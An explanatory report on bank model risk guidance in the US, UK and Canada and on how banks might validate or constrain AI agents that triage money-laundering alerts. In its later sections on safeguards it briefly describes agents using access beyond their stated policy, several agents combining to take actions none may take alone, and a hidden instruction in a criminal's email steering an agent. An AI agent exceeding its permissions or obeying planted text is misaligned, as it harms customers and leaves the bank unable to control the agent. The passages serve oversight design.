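# Bank model risk management and the governance of AI agents in financial crime

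## Model risk management, money-laundering monitoring and AI agents: the basics

Model risk management (MRM) is the practice by which banks inventory, validate, monitor and challenge the quantitative models behind their decisions. It developed around credit scores, trading-risk estimates and capital calculations, and US bank supervisors have asked for it in its present, comprehensive form since 2011. Banks also apply it to anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, the automated screening of customers' transactions for signs that someone is disguising criminal money as legitimate. Some banks now use AI agents for this monitoring. Older models only returned a number, but agents look up information, choose their next step and act, so they can cause harm without anyone relying on their output.

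### Models and model risk

A lender can estimate how likely an applicant is to default by feeding the applicant's income, debts and payment history into a formula fitted to past borrowers. It might then approve every applicant whose estimated chance of default is below 5 percent. The formula is a model, meaning a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates for use in decisions. The field's founding text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It divides a model into three components, which supply data and assumptions, process them, and report the results in a form managers can use. The inputs can include subjective judgements, such as a loan officer's opinion of a borrower's character, as long as the output is a number.

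Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. Suppose a bank's statisticians fit a formula for predicting loan defaults to data from boom years, and applicants it rates at a 3 percent chance of default in fact default at 6 percent. Or suppose the formula is accurate for car buyers, but the bank loses money because a manager in another department uses it to price loans to restaurants. Supervisors said in 2011 that an accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it, and they kept that point in 2026. Managing model risk therefore requires knowing where and for what purpose the bank uses a model, as well as inspecting the model itself.

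### The life of a bank model

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted each entry in a bank's model inventory to show the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. One party keeps the inventory for the whole firm, because business lines that each track only their own models may not notice that a dozen models across the firm depend on the same house-price forecast and would fail together.

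The bank then rates the model's materiality. Under the current guidance, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in the bank's business, and a bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model. The lender's formula has high exposure if it decides two billion dollars of loans and low exposure if it decides who gets a marketing letter. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks ranks above one that does neither. A money-laundering alert score has no loan portfolio behind it, but it should still rank high because the bank runs it to meet a legal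 duty. For a model it deems immaterial, a bank may do little more than identify it and watch for changes.

Developers start with a written statement of the model's purpose and test the model as they build it. They test it on borrowers whose records they did not use to fit it (out-of-sample testing) and on borrowers from a later period (out-of-time testing). In 2011 the agencies also asked developers to test the model with extreme inputs to find where it breaks down, and to assess how its errors would affect any other model that uses its output.

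Validation is the check of whether a model works as intended. It covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Reviewers who assess a model's conceptual soundness check whether its design makes sense, including the choice of variables and data and, for a lending model, whether past borrowers resemble current applicants. One standard test is to change an input slightly and see whether the output changes sharply, which is a sign of an unstable model. Some models have no theory that a reviewer could usefully assess. For those, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now accept other evidence, such as measures of which inputs most affect the result or a comparison with a different model.

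Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the lender approved 10,000 people with an estimated 3 percent chance of default, about 300 should default, and if 600 do, the model needs work. Bankers call this comparison back-testing when it uses a period that played no part in building the model. A trading desk does the same when it forecasts a loss that it should exceed only rarely, then counts how often it does so and checks whether those days come in clusters. These comparisons require the bank to learn the outcome, as a lender does when borrowers repay or default. For models with long forecast horizons, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked in 2011 for early-warning measures in the meantime, but warned that these do not replace back-testing. Where a bank lacks the data, they wanted it to tell senior management and pay more attention to the model's limits.

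Once the model is in use, it needs ongoing monitoring because products, customers and markets change. If staff often overrule it, or if their corrections regularly improve on its results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

After validation, a model needs approval before daily use. A model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or run under very tight constraints, until its owner fixes them, and validators should reject a model that cannot be repaired. The 2026 text allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided that it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and compensates with controls such as caps on use or closer monitoring. Under the 2011 guidance, recently retired models should remain in the inventory.

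### Challenge and the supervisor's tools

These steps are only as good as the people who carry them out. Supervisors call the standard "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A skilled analyst who reports to the model's author has little incentive to object, and one who is willing to object may be ignored if they lack authority. To judge whether challenge is effective, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for actual cases in which validation led the bank to change a model.

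Banks therefore separate the roles. Developers build the model, and a business unit owns it and is accountable for its use. Validators test the model and should have no stake in the result, and risk-control staff can restrict its use. Internal auditors check whether the validators are competent, independent and listened to, rather than repeating the validation. An auditor who has done some of the validation should not assess the bank's model risk management as a whole.

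Users are weaker critics of a model because they tend to question the outputs that hurt them and accept the ones that help. A lending desk tends to accept generous scores. By the same logic, a compliance department with a backlog has little reason to complain about a system that closes too many alerts.

Examiners from the bank's supervisor read policies and validation reports, question staff and sample decisions. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a private finding that the bank must address. The supervisor can also take formal enforcement action. The preamble to a new rule (Federal Register, 2026) lists cease-and-desist orders, civil money penalties and, as a last resort, termination of the bank's deposit insurance. A reckless unsafe practice that is part of a pattern of misconduct, or that causes more than a minimal loss, can bring a penalty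 of up to $25,000 a day under the statute's text, before adjustment for inflation.

That rule set a higher standard for both findings and orders. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may now issue a private finding only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, or for imprudence that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026 for banks under the OCC and the FDIC. The Federal Reserve did not join it but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Opponents had argued that weak policies and procedures give early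 warning of financial trouble, but the agencies replied in the Federal Register that their supervisory experience did not support this.

The change matters more for laundering than for lending. An examiner can still raise a badly validated credit model as a financial risk, because it can lose a bank a great deal of money. A badly validated laundering monitor mostly harms people outside the bank, so an examiner will usually need a breach of law to act on it. Such breaches can be expensive. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that writes AML rules and receives banks' reports. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the fiscal year to September 2025, from three cases, one of them against TD Bank.

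### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Bankers know the 2011 guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Earlier papers, including a 2000 OCC bulletin, had dealt mainly with validation, and SR 11-7 also covered development, use and governance. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. In 2021 the agencies added a statement on model risk in AML systems. On 17 April 2026 they withdrew both the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement and replaced them with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also lists a handbook for examiners and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring among the withdrawn documents.

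| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Deterministic rules | No express exclusion | Excluded where no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins them |
| Model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences", damage to reputation included | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |
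| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
| Banks in view | All, in proportion to their use of models | Chiefly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Banks that depart from it | All banks "should confirm" that their practices conform | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The Federal Reserve and its partners state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) uses the wording "non-compliance with this guidance alone", which probably expresses the same idea more exactly. Supervisors will therefore not criticize a bank just for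 skipping a validation, but they can criticize it for a loss or breach that follows. Since November, the threshold for "unsafe or unsound" has also been higher.

Banks below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The exclusion of deterministic rules matters for financial crime because much money-laundering monitoring consists of them. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer to the same input, for example by flagging any customer who makes several cash deposits just under $10,000. On a plain reading, a rule written from experience is now not a model, because it has no statistical theory behind it. If the bank derived a rule's cut-off from the distribution of its customers' past deposits, it is debatable whether the rule is a model, and the agencies gave no example to clarify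 this.

When a monitor misses a drug gang's account, the people harmed are mostly not the bank's shareholders. SR 11-7 defined model risk in terms of "adverse consequences", a phrase broad enough to include that harm. A definition limited to "adverse financial consequences" leaves less room for it, though a fine on the bank could count.

In the third footnote of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are still expected to govern these systems. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for any tool outside the guidance. SR 11-7 had a comparable footnote on qualitative methods, for which the agencies wanted "a rigorous control process".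 The new wording is looser because it lets the bank decide what is appropriate. AI that is neither generative nor agentic stays in scope, so a machine-learning model that scores transactions for laundering risk still counts as a model and may need validation.

The agencies said in April 2026 that they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Its title is the name US agencies have used for AI since an executive order that autumn.

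### From a transaction to the police

US law requires banks to report suspected crime, and monitoring exists to find it. Examiners work from a common manual, and the chapter on suspicious activity in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes the chain from end to end. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank supervisors agree on examination standards. BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law behind the reporting duty.)

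The process starts with an alert, which is a transaction or customer flagged for review. Some alerts come from a teller who notices something odd or from a police inquiry, but large banks also use software to screen transactions. Rule-based systems apply filters, such as cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, or repeated deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 in fifteen days. Both patterns suggest structuring, which means splitting cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash transactions. What the manual calls "intelligent" systems compare customers with their own history or with similar customers, so they can flag a florist whose wire transfers look like a shipping company's.

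The bank must decide how sensitive to make the filters, since stricter alert criteria miss more suspicious activity and looser ones give staff more alerts than they can handle. In its examination procedures, the FFIEC has examiners verify that a bank has enough staff to review its alerts, and it warns against reducing alerts merely to match existing staffing. The manual also calls for independent validation of the monitoring system's programming and effectiveness. Because this expectation is part of the AML rulebook, it applies even to the simple monitoring rules that SR 26-2 no longer covers.

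An investigator tries to explain the alert using account records, the file the bank built when it took on the customer, and outside sources such as news searches. Most unusual transactions have ordinary explanations, such as an inheritance or a house sale. If no innocent explanation fits, the investigator writes up the findings with a recommendation and passes them to a person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The duty to report suspected laundering begins at $5,000 and applies when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" it. The bank does not have to prove or even identify the underlying crime. The FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's process, not individual decisions, unless a failure to file is significant or shows bad faith.

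A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. The period starts when someone at the bank has reviewed the activity and knows or has reason to suspect that it meets the legal definition, not when the alert is generated. An unopened alert is therefore not late, although the FFIEC expects banks to review alerts within a reasonable time. A backlog can hide a good deal of crime before any deadline applies. The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a report.

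FinCEN's database received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, from banks and other businesses that must file them. Police and other agencies searched the database, which also holds routine cash reports, more than 63.9 million times that year. About 61 million of those searches ran through agencies' own integrated systems, so the total is a poor guide to how often an investigator read a report. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched the data in 94 percent of their cases, and 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened began with a filing, nearly always a SAR. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to bank reports, though some of those were routine cash reports and the FBI may already have been looking at the suspect. The 11.7 percent figure is the best evidence that reports start cases that would otherwise have started later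 or not at all. The record on how much laundering the chain catches overall is poor.

### The alert-triage agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, calling tools and taking actions, with limited human direction. A tool can be anything software can operate, such as a database query, a web search or a payment instruction. Usually a large language model chooses which tool to use. It receives the goal and the record so far, picks a tool, receives the result, and repeats the process until it reaches an answer or a limit.

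The obvious job for an agent in AML work is the investigator's first pass. An alert-triage agent reads an alert, looks up account data, and recommends closing or escalating the case. Suppose a bakery deposits $9,200, $8,800 and $9,400 in cash on three days of one week, triggering the rule for deposits just under $10,000. The agent pulls the bakery's history and finds similar deposits in the same week of the previous year, the week before Christmas. It checks the customer file, compares the bakery's takings with those of other bakeries, searches the news for the owner's name, and writes half a page recommending that the bank close the alert. Another case may take four steps or forty, in an order no one set in advance.

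What happens to the half page depends on the permissions the bank has granted the agent, and the underlying software might be identical whatever they are. A cautious bank has an investigator read it and decide. A bolder one lets the agent close the cases it classes as harmless and pass on the rest. A wrongly closed case then tends to go unnoticed, because the investigator, the SAR and the police all come later in the chain. A bank could also let the agent draft the SAR, put a hold on a payment or write to the customer for an explanation. Writing to the customer is risky because one careless sentence could reveal a report that the law requires the bank to keep secret.

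This agent fits the word "model" less well than the lender's formula does. The definition calls for quantitative estimates, but the agent produces a recommendation and some prose, and it picks its own inputs as it works. Still, it turns customer data into a judgement that the bank relies on, and it can be wrong or misused much as a credit score can. SR 26-2 divides the bakery's case oddly. The rule that raised the alert probably falls outside the guidance, a machine-learning score that moved the alert up the queue would fall inside, and the agent that closed it falls outside. The Bank Secrecy Act applies at every stage.

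So a bank that gives this job to an agent has to satisfy its supervisor and itself, but SR 26-2 does not set out how. Should the bank have to prove through validation that the agent works as intended, limit what the agent may do so that its mistakes stay small, or answer only for the results, meaning the crime it reports and the crime it misses?

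## The view that agents can be validated as models are

The simplest answer is to treat the agent as one more model. Suppose the alert-triage agent mistakes a money launderer's cash for Christmas takings and closes his case. An older alert-scoring model could have led to the same result by ranking him at the bottom of the queue. Either way, the bank has relied on software that misjudged customer data, the laundering continues, and any fine is just as large. On this view, it makes little sense to require independent validation for the scoring model but not for the agent.

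Banks also have much of what they would need to validate agents. They employ validators who are used to challenging developers, and they keep inventories to which agents could be added. In *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that banks have so far governed AI largely through model risk management and third-party risk management, the checks they run on vendors. (Mythos is Anthropic's AI model.) If so, validating agents would continue an existing practice, and the US exclusion of April 2026 departed from it.

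### Where the framework holds and where it strains

Seven weeks before supervisors withdrew SR 11-7, Krishan Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, argued that banks could validate agents as they do models. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article for the risk managers' association GARP, Sharma (2026) wrote that the principles of sound governance, independent validation and effective challenge "remain conceptually robust". He thinks treating agents as ordinary software would be worse. Ordinary software follows fixed instructions, so a technology department can test whether it runs as written. An AI system's output changes with its data and context, so a bank that tested it only as software could miss biased results or unstable behaviour. He warned that abandoning the guidance "would risk creating a regulatory vacuum".

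Sharma defended the framework but conceded that it had limits. He thought SR 11-7's definition of a model, which required a quantitative estimate, might be too narrow for systems that learn and initiate actions. The guidance's validation tools suit models that stay the same between reviews, but an adaptive system can change a great deal without any formal redevelopment to alert the validator. He wanted supervisors to clarify how much explanation is enough, and he worried that reliance on a few AI vendors could cause correlated failures across banks. He proposed supplementing periodic validation with continuous monitoring and "use-based controls", which restrict where and how a bank may apply a system. His article rests on professional judgement and reports no tests of agents.

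The agencies did revise SR 11-7 that April, but they left out the systems he had most wanted the revision to address. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, reported that many model risk professionals welcomed the chance to concentrate on the models that matter most, but that there was concern about the omission of generative and agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change in remarks published on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026), noting that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time. She also asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, so the US position may still change.

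Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, has defended existing supervision with a broader claim than Sharma's. In a September opinion article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argued that federal guidance had stopped short of rules but that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That could be true even if validators could not test an agent as they test a credit score, since examiners have other tools.

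State supervisors are also preparing to examine banks' AI. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, Pape (2026) reported the same month in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, including many below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2.

### Britain and Canada count AI as a model

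The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's bank supervisor and part of the Bank of England, sets out five principles for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and risk mitigation. They apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, "regardless of technology", including models from vendors. The PRA also expects each firm to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

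Its definition of a model, like the one in SR 11-7, starts from a quantitative method. But the method only has to turn input data into output, and the output can be qualitative, so a half-page recommendation to close a bakery's alert could qualify. In *From principle to practice*, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte advised banks to assume that the principles apply in full to any AI model that meets the definition. A bank could still dispute whether an agent that chooses its own next step is a "quantitative method".

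On 16 April 2026, the day before US agencies withdrew SR 11-7, the PRA extended the use of its statement. Under *LIAF01/26* (2026), firms must now also assess how they manage stress-test models against it. But the statement covers only firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which leaves a gap for financial crime. A smaller bank that uses the standard capital formulas falls outside it, no matter how many laundering alerts its agent closes. The PRA does invite such banks to apply the principles voluntarily.

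Britain also does not rely on model rules alone. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, published separate expectations for agentic AI in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The document is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

Canada has gone further than Britain. Its bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will bring *Guideline E-23* into effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that "processes input data to generate results". The earlier version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. Financial firms complained during the consultation that the new definition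 was too broad, and OSFI replied that it was "intentionally broad". When firms asked how expectations for generative AI differed from those for traditional models, OSFI answered that the principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling".

The breadth is tolerable because the duties scale with risk. Autonomy, customer impact and regulatory risk are among the factors in a model's rating. A bank could give a low risk rating to a chatbot that summarizes documents, but it would struggle to justify one for an agent that closes laundering alerts on its own.

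OSFI also answered two common objections to validating agents. The first was that no one can approve changes to a model that is always changing. OSFI replied that the bank should set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. The second was that banks have little control over vendors' updates and need time to validate them after deployment. OSFI refused a grace period, but it lets banks adopt policies that allow limited, specific uses before validation is complete. It holds the bank responsible for obtaining enough documentation, even when a vendor will not share it.

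| | United States: SR 26-2 | United Kingdom: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model produces | Quantitative estimates | Output, numerical or not | "Results" |
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since 17 April 2026 | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Main firms in scope | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms that use their own models to set capital | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
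| Generative and agentic AI | Out of scope | No exclusion | No exclusion; definition names AI |

A broad definition puts the agent in the inventory. The validator assigned to it still needs a method.

### An agent as a decision process

Matthew Dixon, of the firm Quiota, has proposed one that extends existing practice. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, starts from the observation that accuracy is a poor test for a system that acts. An agent can forecast well and decide badly, or reach good results from bad beliefs. He describes the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical tool for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. It has these parts:

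- hidden states *s*, which in the bakery's case might be "innocent" and "laundering";
- observations *o*, such as account records, with Z(o, s) as the probability of seeing *o* when the true state is *s*;
- transition probabilities T(s, s′), the chance that state *s* turns into state *s′* by the next step;
- actions *a*, such as closing the alert or escalating it;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s*.

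"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one and not on the path that led there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ) ],

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Because the agent cannot see the state, it needs a belief b(s), a probability for each possible state. After a new observation, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

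b′(s′) = Z(o, s′) × Σₛ T(s, s′) b(s), divided by the sum of the same expression over all states.

Suppose 2 percent of the customers who trigger the cash-deposit rule are launderers, and that no customer starts or stops laundering during the inquiry. The agent finds that the bakery made similar deposits the previous December. Suppose 60 percent of innocent customers would show that pattern, but 10 percent of launderers would. The chance that the bakery is laundering money is now (0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.60), or about 0.34 percent.

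Whether the agent should close the bakery's alert depends on the reward. If missing a launderer is 200 times as bad as spending an investigator's time on a review, the agent should escalate whenever the chance of laundering exceeds 0.5 percent, so it should close this alert. If missing a launderer is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent and the agent should escalate the alert on the same evidence.

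By a known theorem, an agent that updates its belief correctly can discard the rest of its history and still act optimally. Dixon therefore makes the belief the first thing to validate. In his scheme, a large language model updates the belief in place of Bayes' rule. It reads news articles, emails and account notes, for which no one could write down the likelihood Z(o, s), and returns a probability for each state.

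The validator can then test the agent in layers:

- **Information.** Dixon proves that an ideal decision-maker never does worse with more information. The question for the bank is whether an extra source, such as a news search, is worth its cost and risk.
- **Beliefs.** Of all the customers to whom the agent gives a 10 percent chance of laundering, about 10 percent should be launderers. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true.
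- **Forecasts.** The validator compares predictions based on the beliefs, such as how much cash the customer will deposit next month, with what happened. In finance, the usual measure is the correlation between the two.
- **Actions.** The validator compares the total reward from the agent's decisions with the reward from a benchmark policy. For alert triage, that could be the decisions the bank's investigators make now.
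- **Utility.** An agent can pursue the wrong objective perfectly. In the bakery example, this is the question of whether a missed launderer counts for 200 reviews or 1,000. A bank that considers only its own losses will choose a lower number than the launderer's victims would.

The layers help to locate a fault. If the agent closes a case it should have escalated, the cause may be a missing record, a bad probability, or a sensible probability with the wrong threshold, and each needs a different repair. Dixon also warns that the list of states can be incomplete. If the agent can choose only between "innocent" and "laundering", neither fits a customer whose account a fraudster has taken over, and better calibration will not help. He writes total model risk as the sum of the errors in states, beliefs, forecasts, actions and utility. Those errors are in different units, so the formula is more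 useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

In Dixon's version of the formalism, the next state depends on the current state but not on what the agent does, although the usual form includes the agent's action. This simplification suits a small investor whose trades do not move the economy, but not an agent that writes to a customer for an explanation, because a launderer who receives the letter may empty the account. To validate such an agent, the bank would need to estimate how customers respond to the agent's actions, which is much harder than estimating what their records look like.

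### What the portfolio study demonstrated

Dixon tried the method on an investment agent that managed seven large US shares, a gold fund and a Treasury bond fund, using market data from June 2024 to June 2026. The hidden state was the economic climate, which could be AI Boom, Soft Landing, Inflation Shock, Recession or Crisis. Each month an OpenAI language model received a summary of market and economic data and its own previous probabilities, and returned a new probability for each climate. Conventional formulas turned those probabilities into forecasts of returns and the forecasts into a portfolio.

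The portfolio earned 15.9 percent a year, while one that held equal amounts of all nine assets earned 23.1 percent. The agent did better on measures that account for risk. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides return by volatility, was 1.68 against 1.26, and its worst fall from a peak was 7.8 percent against 11.8 percent. Dixon then removed parts of the system. Without the language model's probabilities, the Sharpe ratio was 1.60, which suggests they helped a little. Feeding the economic data straight into the forecasts lowered the ratio to 1.46. This is possible because the theorem that more information never hurts applies only to an ideal decision-maker, which this forecasting formula was not.

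The most useful result for a validator came from the belief layer. The agent gave Crisis an average probability of 55 percent, but only a third of the periods counted as crises. It gave AI Boom an average of 7 percent, but 28 percent of the periods counted as booms. The agent was consistently too pessimistic, which may partly explain its small losses. A validator who looked only at the risk-adjusted results would have passed the agent and learned about the bias only when the market changed.

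Dixon acknowledges that 18 decision periods are too few for firm conclusions about calibration. Nobody observes whether the economy is in "Crisis", so he labelled each period afterwards from the returns that followed. The risk-parity benchmark, which spreads risk evenly across assets, matches the equal-holdings portfolio to four decimal places on every measure. That is very unlikely for assets as different as Nvidia shares and Treasury bonds, so one of the benchmarks probably did not run as described. The utility test scored each portfolio with a formula much like the one the agent's optimizer maximizes, so it did not test whether that was the right objective.

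The larger limit is that the language model chose no actions and called no tools. It filled in one step of a fixed sequence, which could be separated into layers because Dixon designed it that way. The alert-triage agent chooses what to look up next and moves from evidence to recommendation in a single run of text. A bank that wanted to validate it in layers would have to build it to record its probabilities separately, before making its recommendation.

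### Validating the alert-triage agent

The three parts of validation give the bank a workable plan for its agent, but the evidence for some parts would be much easier to get than for others.

To assess conceptual soundness, the validator first needs a record of the agent's design: its purpose and approved uses, the version of the language model, its written instructions, the databases and tools it can reach, and when it must stop and ask a person. OSFI's inventory requirements already cover some of this, including the model's version, data sources, dependencies and approved uses. No theory explains why a language model gives one fact more weight than another, so the validator could use the comparisons that the Federal Reserve accepts in place of theory. Experienced investigators could review a few hundred old alerts without seeing the agent's recommendations, and the validator could study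 the cases where they and the agent disagree.

The bank can also adapt the old test of changing an input slightly. The validator would change details that should not matter, such as the owner's name or the order of the documents, and count how often the recommendation changes. They would then change a detail that should matter, for instance by removing last December's deposits, and check that the agent becomes more suspicious. If the agent states a probability of laundering, the validator should also look for cases it closed despite a probability above the bank's threshold. Such cases would show that the stated probability does not determine the decision, so checking whether the probabilities are calibrated would reveal little about how the agent acts.

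Outcomes analysis requires knowing which customers were launderers, and the bank seldom finds out. Past investigators' decisions are plentiful, but they show only whether the agent agrees with people who may have been wrong. Convictions are more reliable, but they are few and come years late. Staff could plant invented launderers among the alerts, but this would test the agent only on schemes that the staff can imagine. The best routine evidence probably comes from having a person do a second, full review of randomly chosen closed cases.

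Such a sample has to be large. If reviewers recheck 300 closures and find no mistakes, the bank can be reasonably sure only that the error rate is below 1 percent, because a 1 percent error rate would still produce a clean sample of that size about one time in twenty. With 100,000 closures a year, the bank could still be missing nearly 1,000 launderers. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 clean reviews, and those would still rule out only the mistakes that a human reviewer can spot.

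Ongoing monitoring is the easiest of the three for a bank to start now, and the agent needs it more than a credit score does. Dixon points out that a vendor's update can change the agent's beliefs even when the evidence stays the same. OSFI wants banks to track outside changes such as version updates, set thresholds for breaches and have processes for models that make decisions autonomously. For alert triage, the bank could keep a fixed set of several hundred old alerts and run the agent on them before each new version goes live. It could also watch the share of alerts the agent closes in each category. If the share of cash-deposit alerts it closes jumps from 80 to 90 percent in the week after an update, someone should find out why before the agent closes any more.

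## The view that agents need limits on action more than validation

An agent that can close a case or block an account has much in common with an employee who has a login. Banks give a new teller a cash limit, require a colleague's approval above it, record each transaction, make a manager responsible, and cut off the teller's access if something looks wrong. They do not validate the teller as they would a formula, and these controls work even when the bank cannot predict the teller's judgement. On this view, a bank should govern agents mainly through equivalent controls (permissions, transaction limits, logs, a means of suspension and a named owner) and give validation a smaller role.

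### Why validation may not keep up

Chris Stanley wrote in American Banker in June 2026 (*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*) that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for generative AI and adaptive fraud-detection tools. A credit model takes defined inputs, applies a documented method and returns an estimate, so validators can understand its behaviour before anyone uses it. The newer tools keep changing after launch, partly because vendors update the underlying models. Their inputs also shift as criminals change tactics. Staff apply the tools to problems developers never anticipated, so the bank has to keep managing which uses are proper.

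Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A bank can often keep an agent on a fixed version of its language model, at least until the vendor retires that version. Changing inputs also cause problems for ordinary systems that detect money laundering, which is one reason supervisors ask for ongoing monitoring. The concern about unforeseen uses is the most specific to generative AI, and limiting an agent's permissions addresses it directly. If the alert-triage agent's credentials give it access only to the case system and account histories, nobody can use it to approve loans.

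Stanley claims that banks cannot *fully* validate such systems, which leaves room for partial tests that can still find serious faults. His argument is a stronger case for moving effort from one large check before launch to controls that operate afterwards. He adds that waiting also carries risk, because criminals will not stop using their own tools while a bank validates its systems.

The number of agents also makes validation harder. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by BNY, a large US bank, that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. No validation team could review each of those agents as closely as it reviews a credit-scoring model. The bank could instead limit what every agent on the platform can do, for example by offering no tool that moves money. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC,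 and his colleagues want software to make such actions unavailable, because a written policy against them depends on every builder following it.

An agent's limits are also easier to check than its judgement. A bank needs thousands of reviews that find no errors to be reasonably sure that an agent rarely closes the wrong alert. Its staff can test whether the agent can send a payment by trying to make a test copy send one. One success shows that it can, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, so the bank also has to inspect how the platform enforces the limit.

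A limit also caps the harm, whatever the cause. If an agent can block at most 20 accounts a day and a manager reviews the blocks each morning, a faulty vendor update, a misread record or a hidden instruction in a criminal's email could wrongly block at most 20 accounts before the next review.

Supporters of this view can also point to the danger of putting different things under one label. Such category errors can compound and create blind spots in supervision, according to a piece published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Its example is the early 2000s, when markets and regulators treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, from company bonds to slices of repackaged mortgage securities. A supervisor who treats an agent as another model could likewise check its estimates closely and overlook its access to the payment system.

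### What the safeguards involve

Permissions determine what the agent can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, the alert-triage agent would get a credential that lets it read customer records but not change them. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent whose policy is read-only but whose credential allows writing. Several agents can also do together what none can do alone, such as when one retrieves the data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, so a bank has to test the permissions of the whole system. Banks with many old systems may struggle to list the tools an agent can use, and Hsu and colleagues think such deployments deserve close scrutiny.

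Transaction limits cap the value, number and speed of an agent's actions. A bank can also cap the steps, time and money it spends on each case, and issue credentials that expire.

Logs record every tool call and the evidence behind each decision. If the agent clears the bakery without opening the previous December's deposits, the bank can see that in the log. A log alone does not prevent mistakes, but without one the bank could not reconstruct them, and a validator would have little to study.

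To suspend an agent, a bank needs a switch it has tested and people who can take over the work. A bank that dismissed its investigators once the agent could handle their alerts would find it hard to turn the agent off, because a backlog would start growing the same day.

The named owner answers for the agent's performance. A contributor to American Banker proposed testing whether a bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. A committee or department would not count. The owner needs the authority to suspend the agent, because otherwise they would only take the blame for failures they could not stop.

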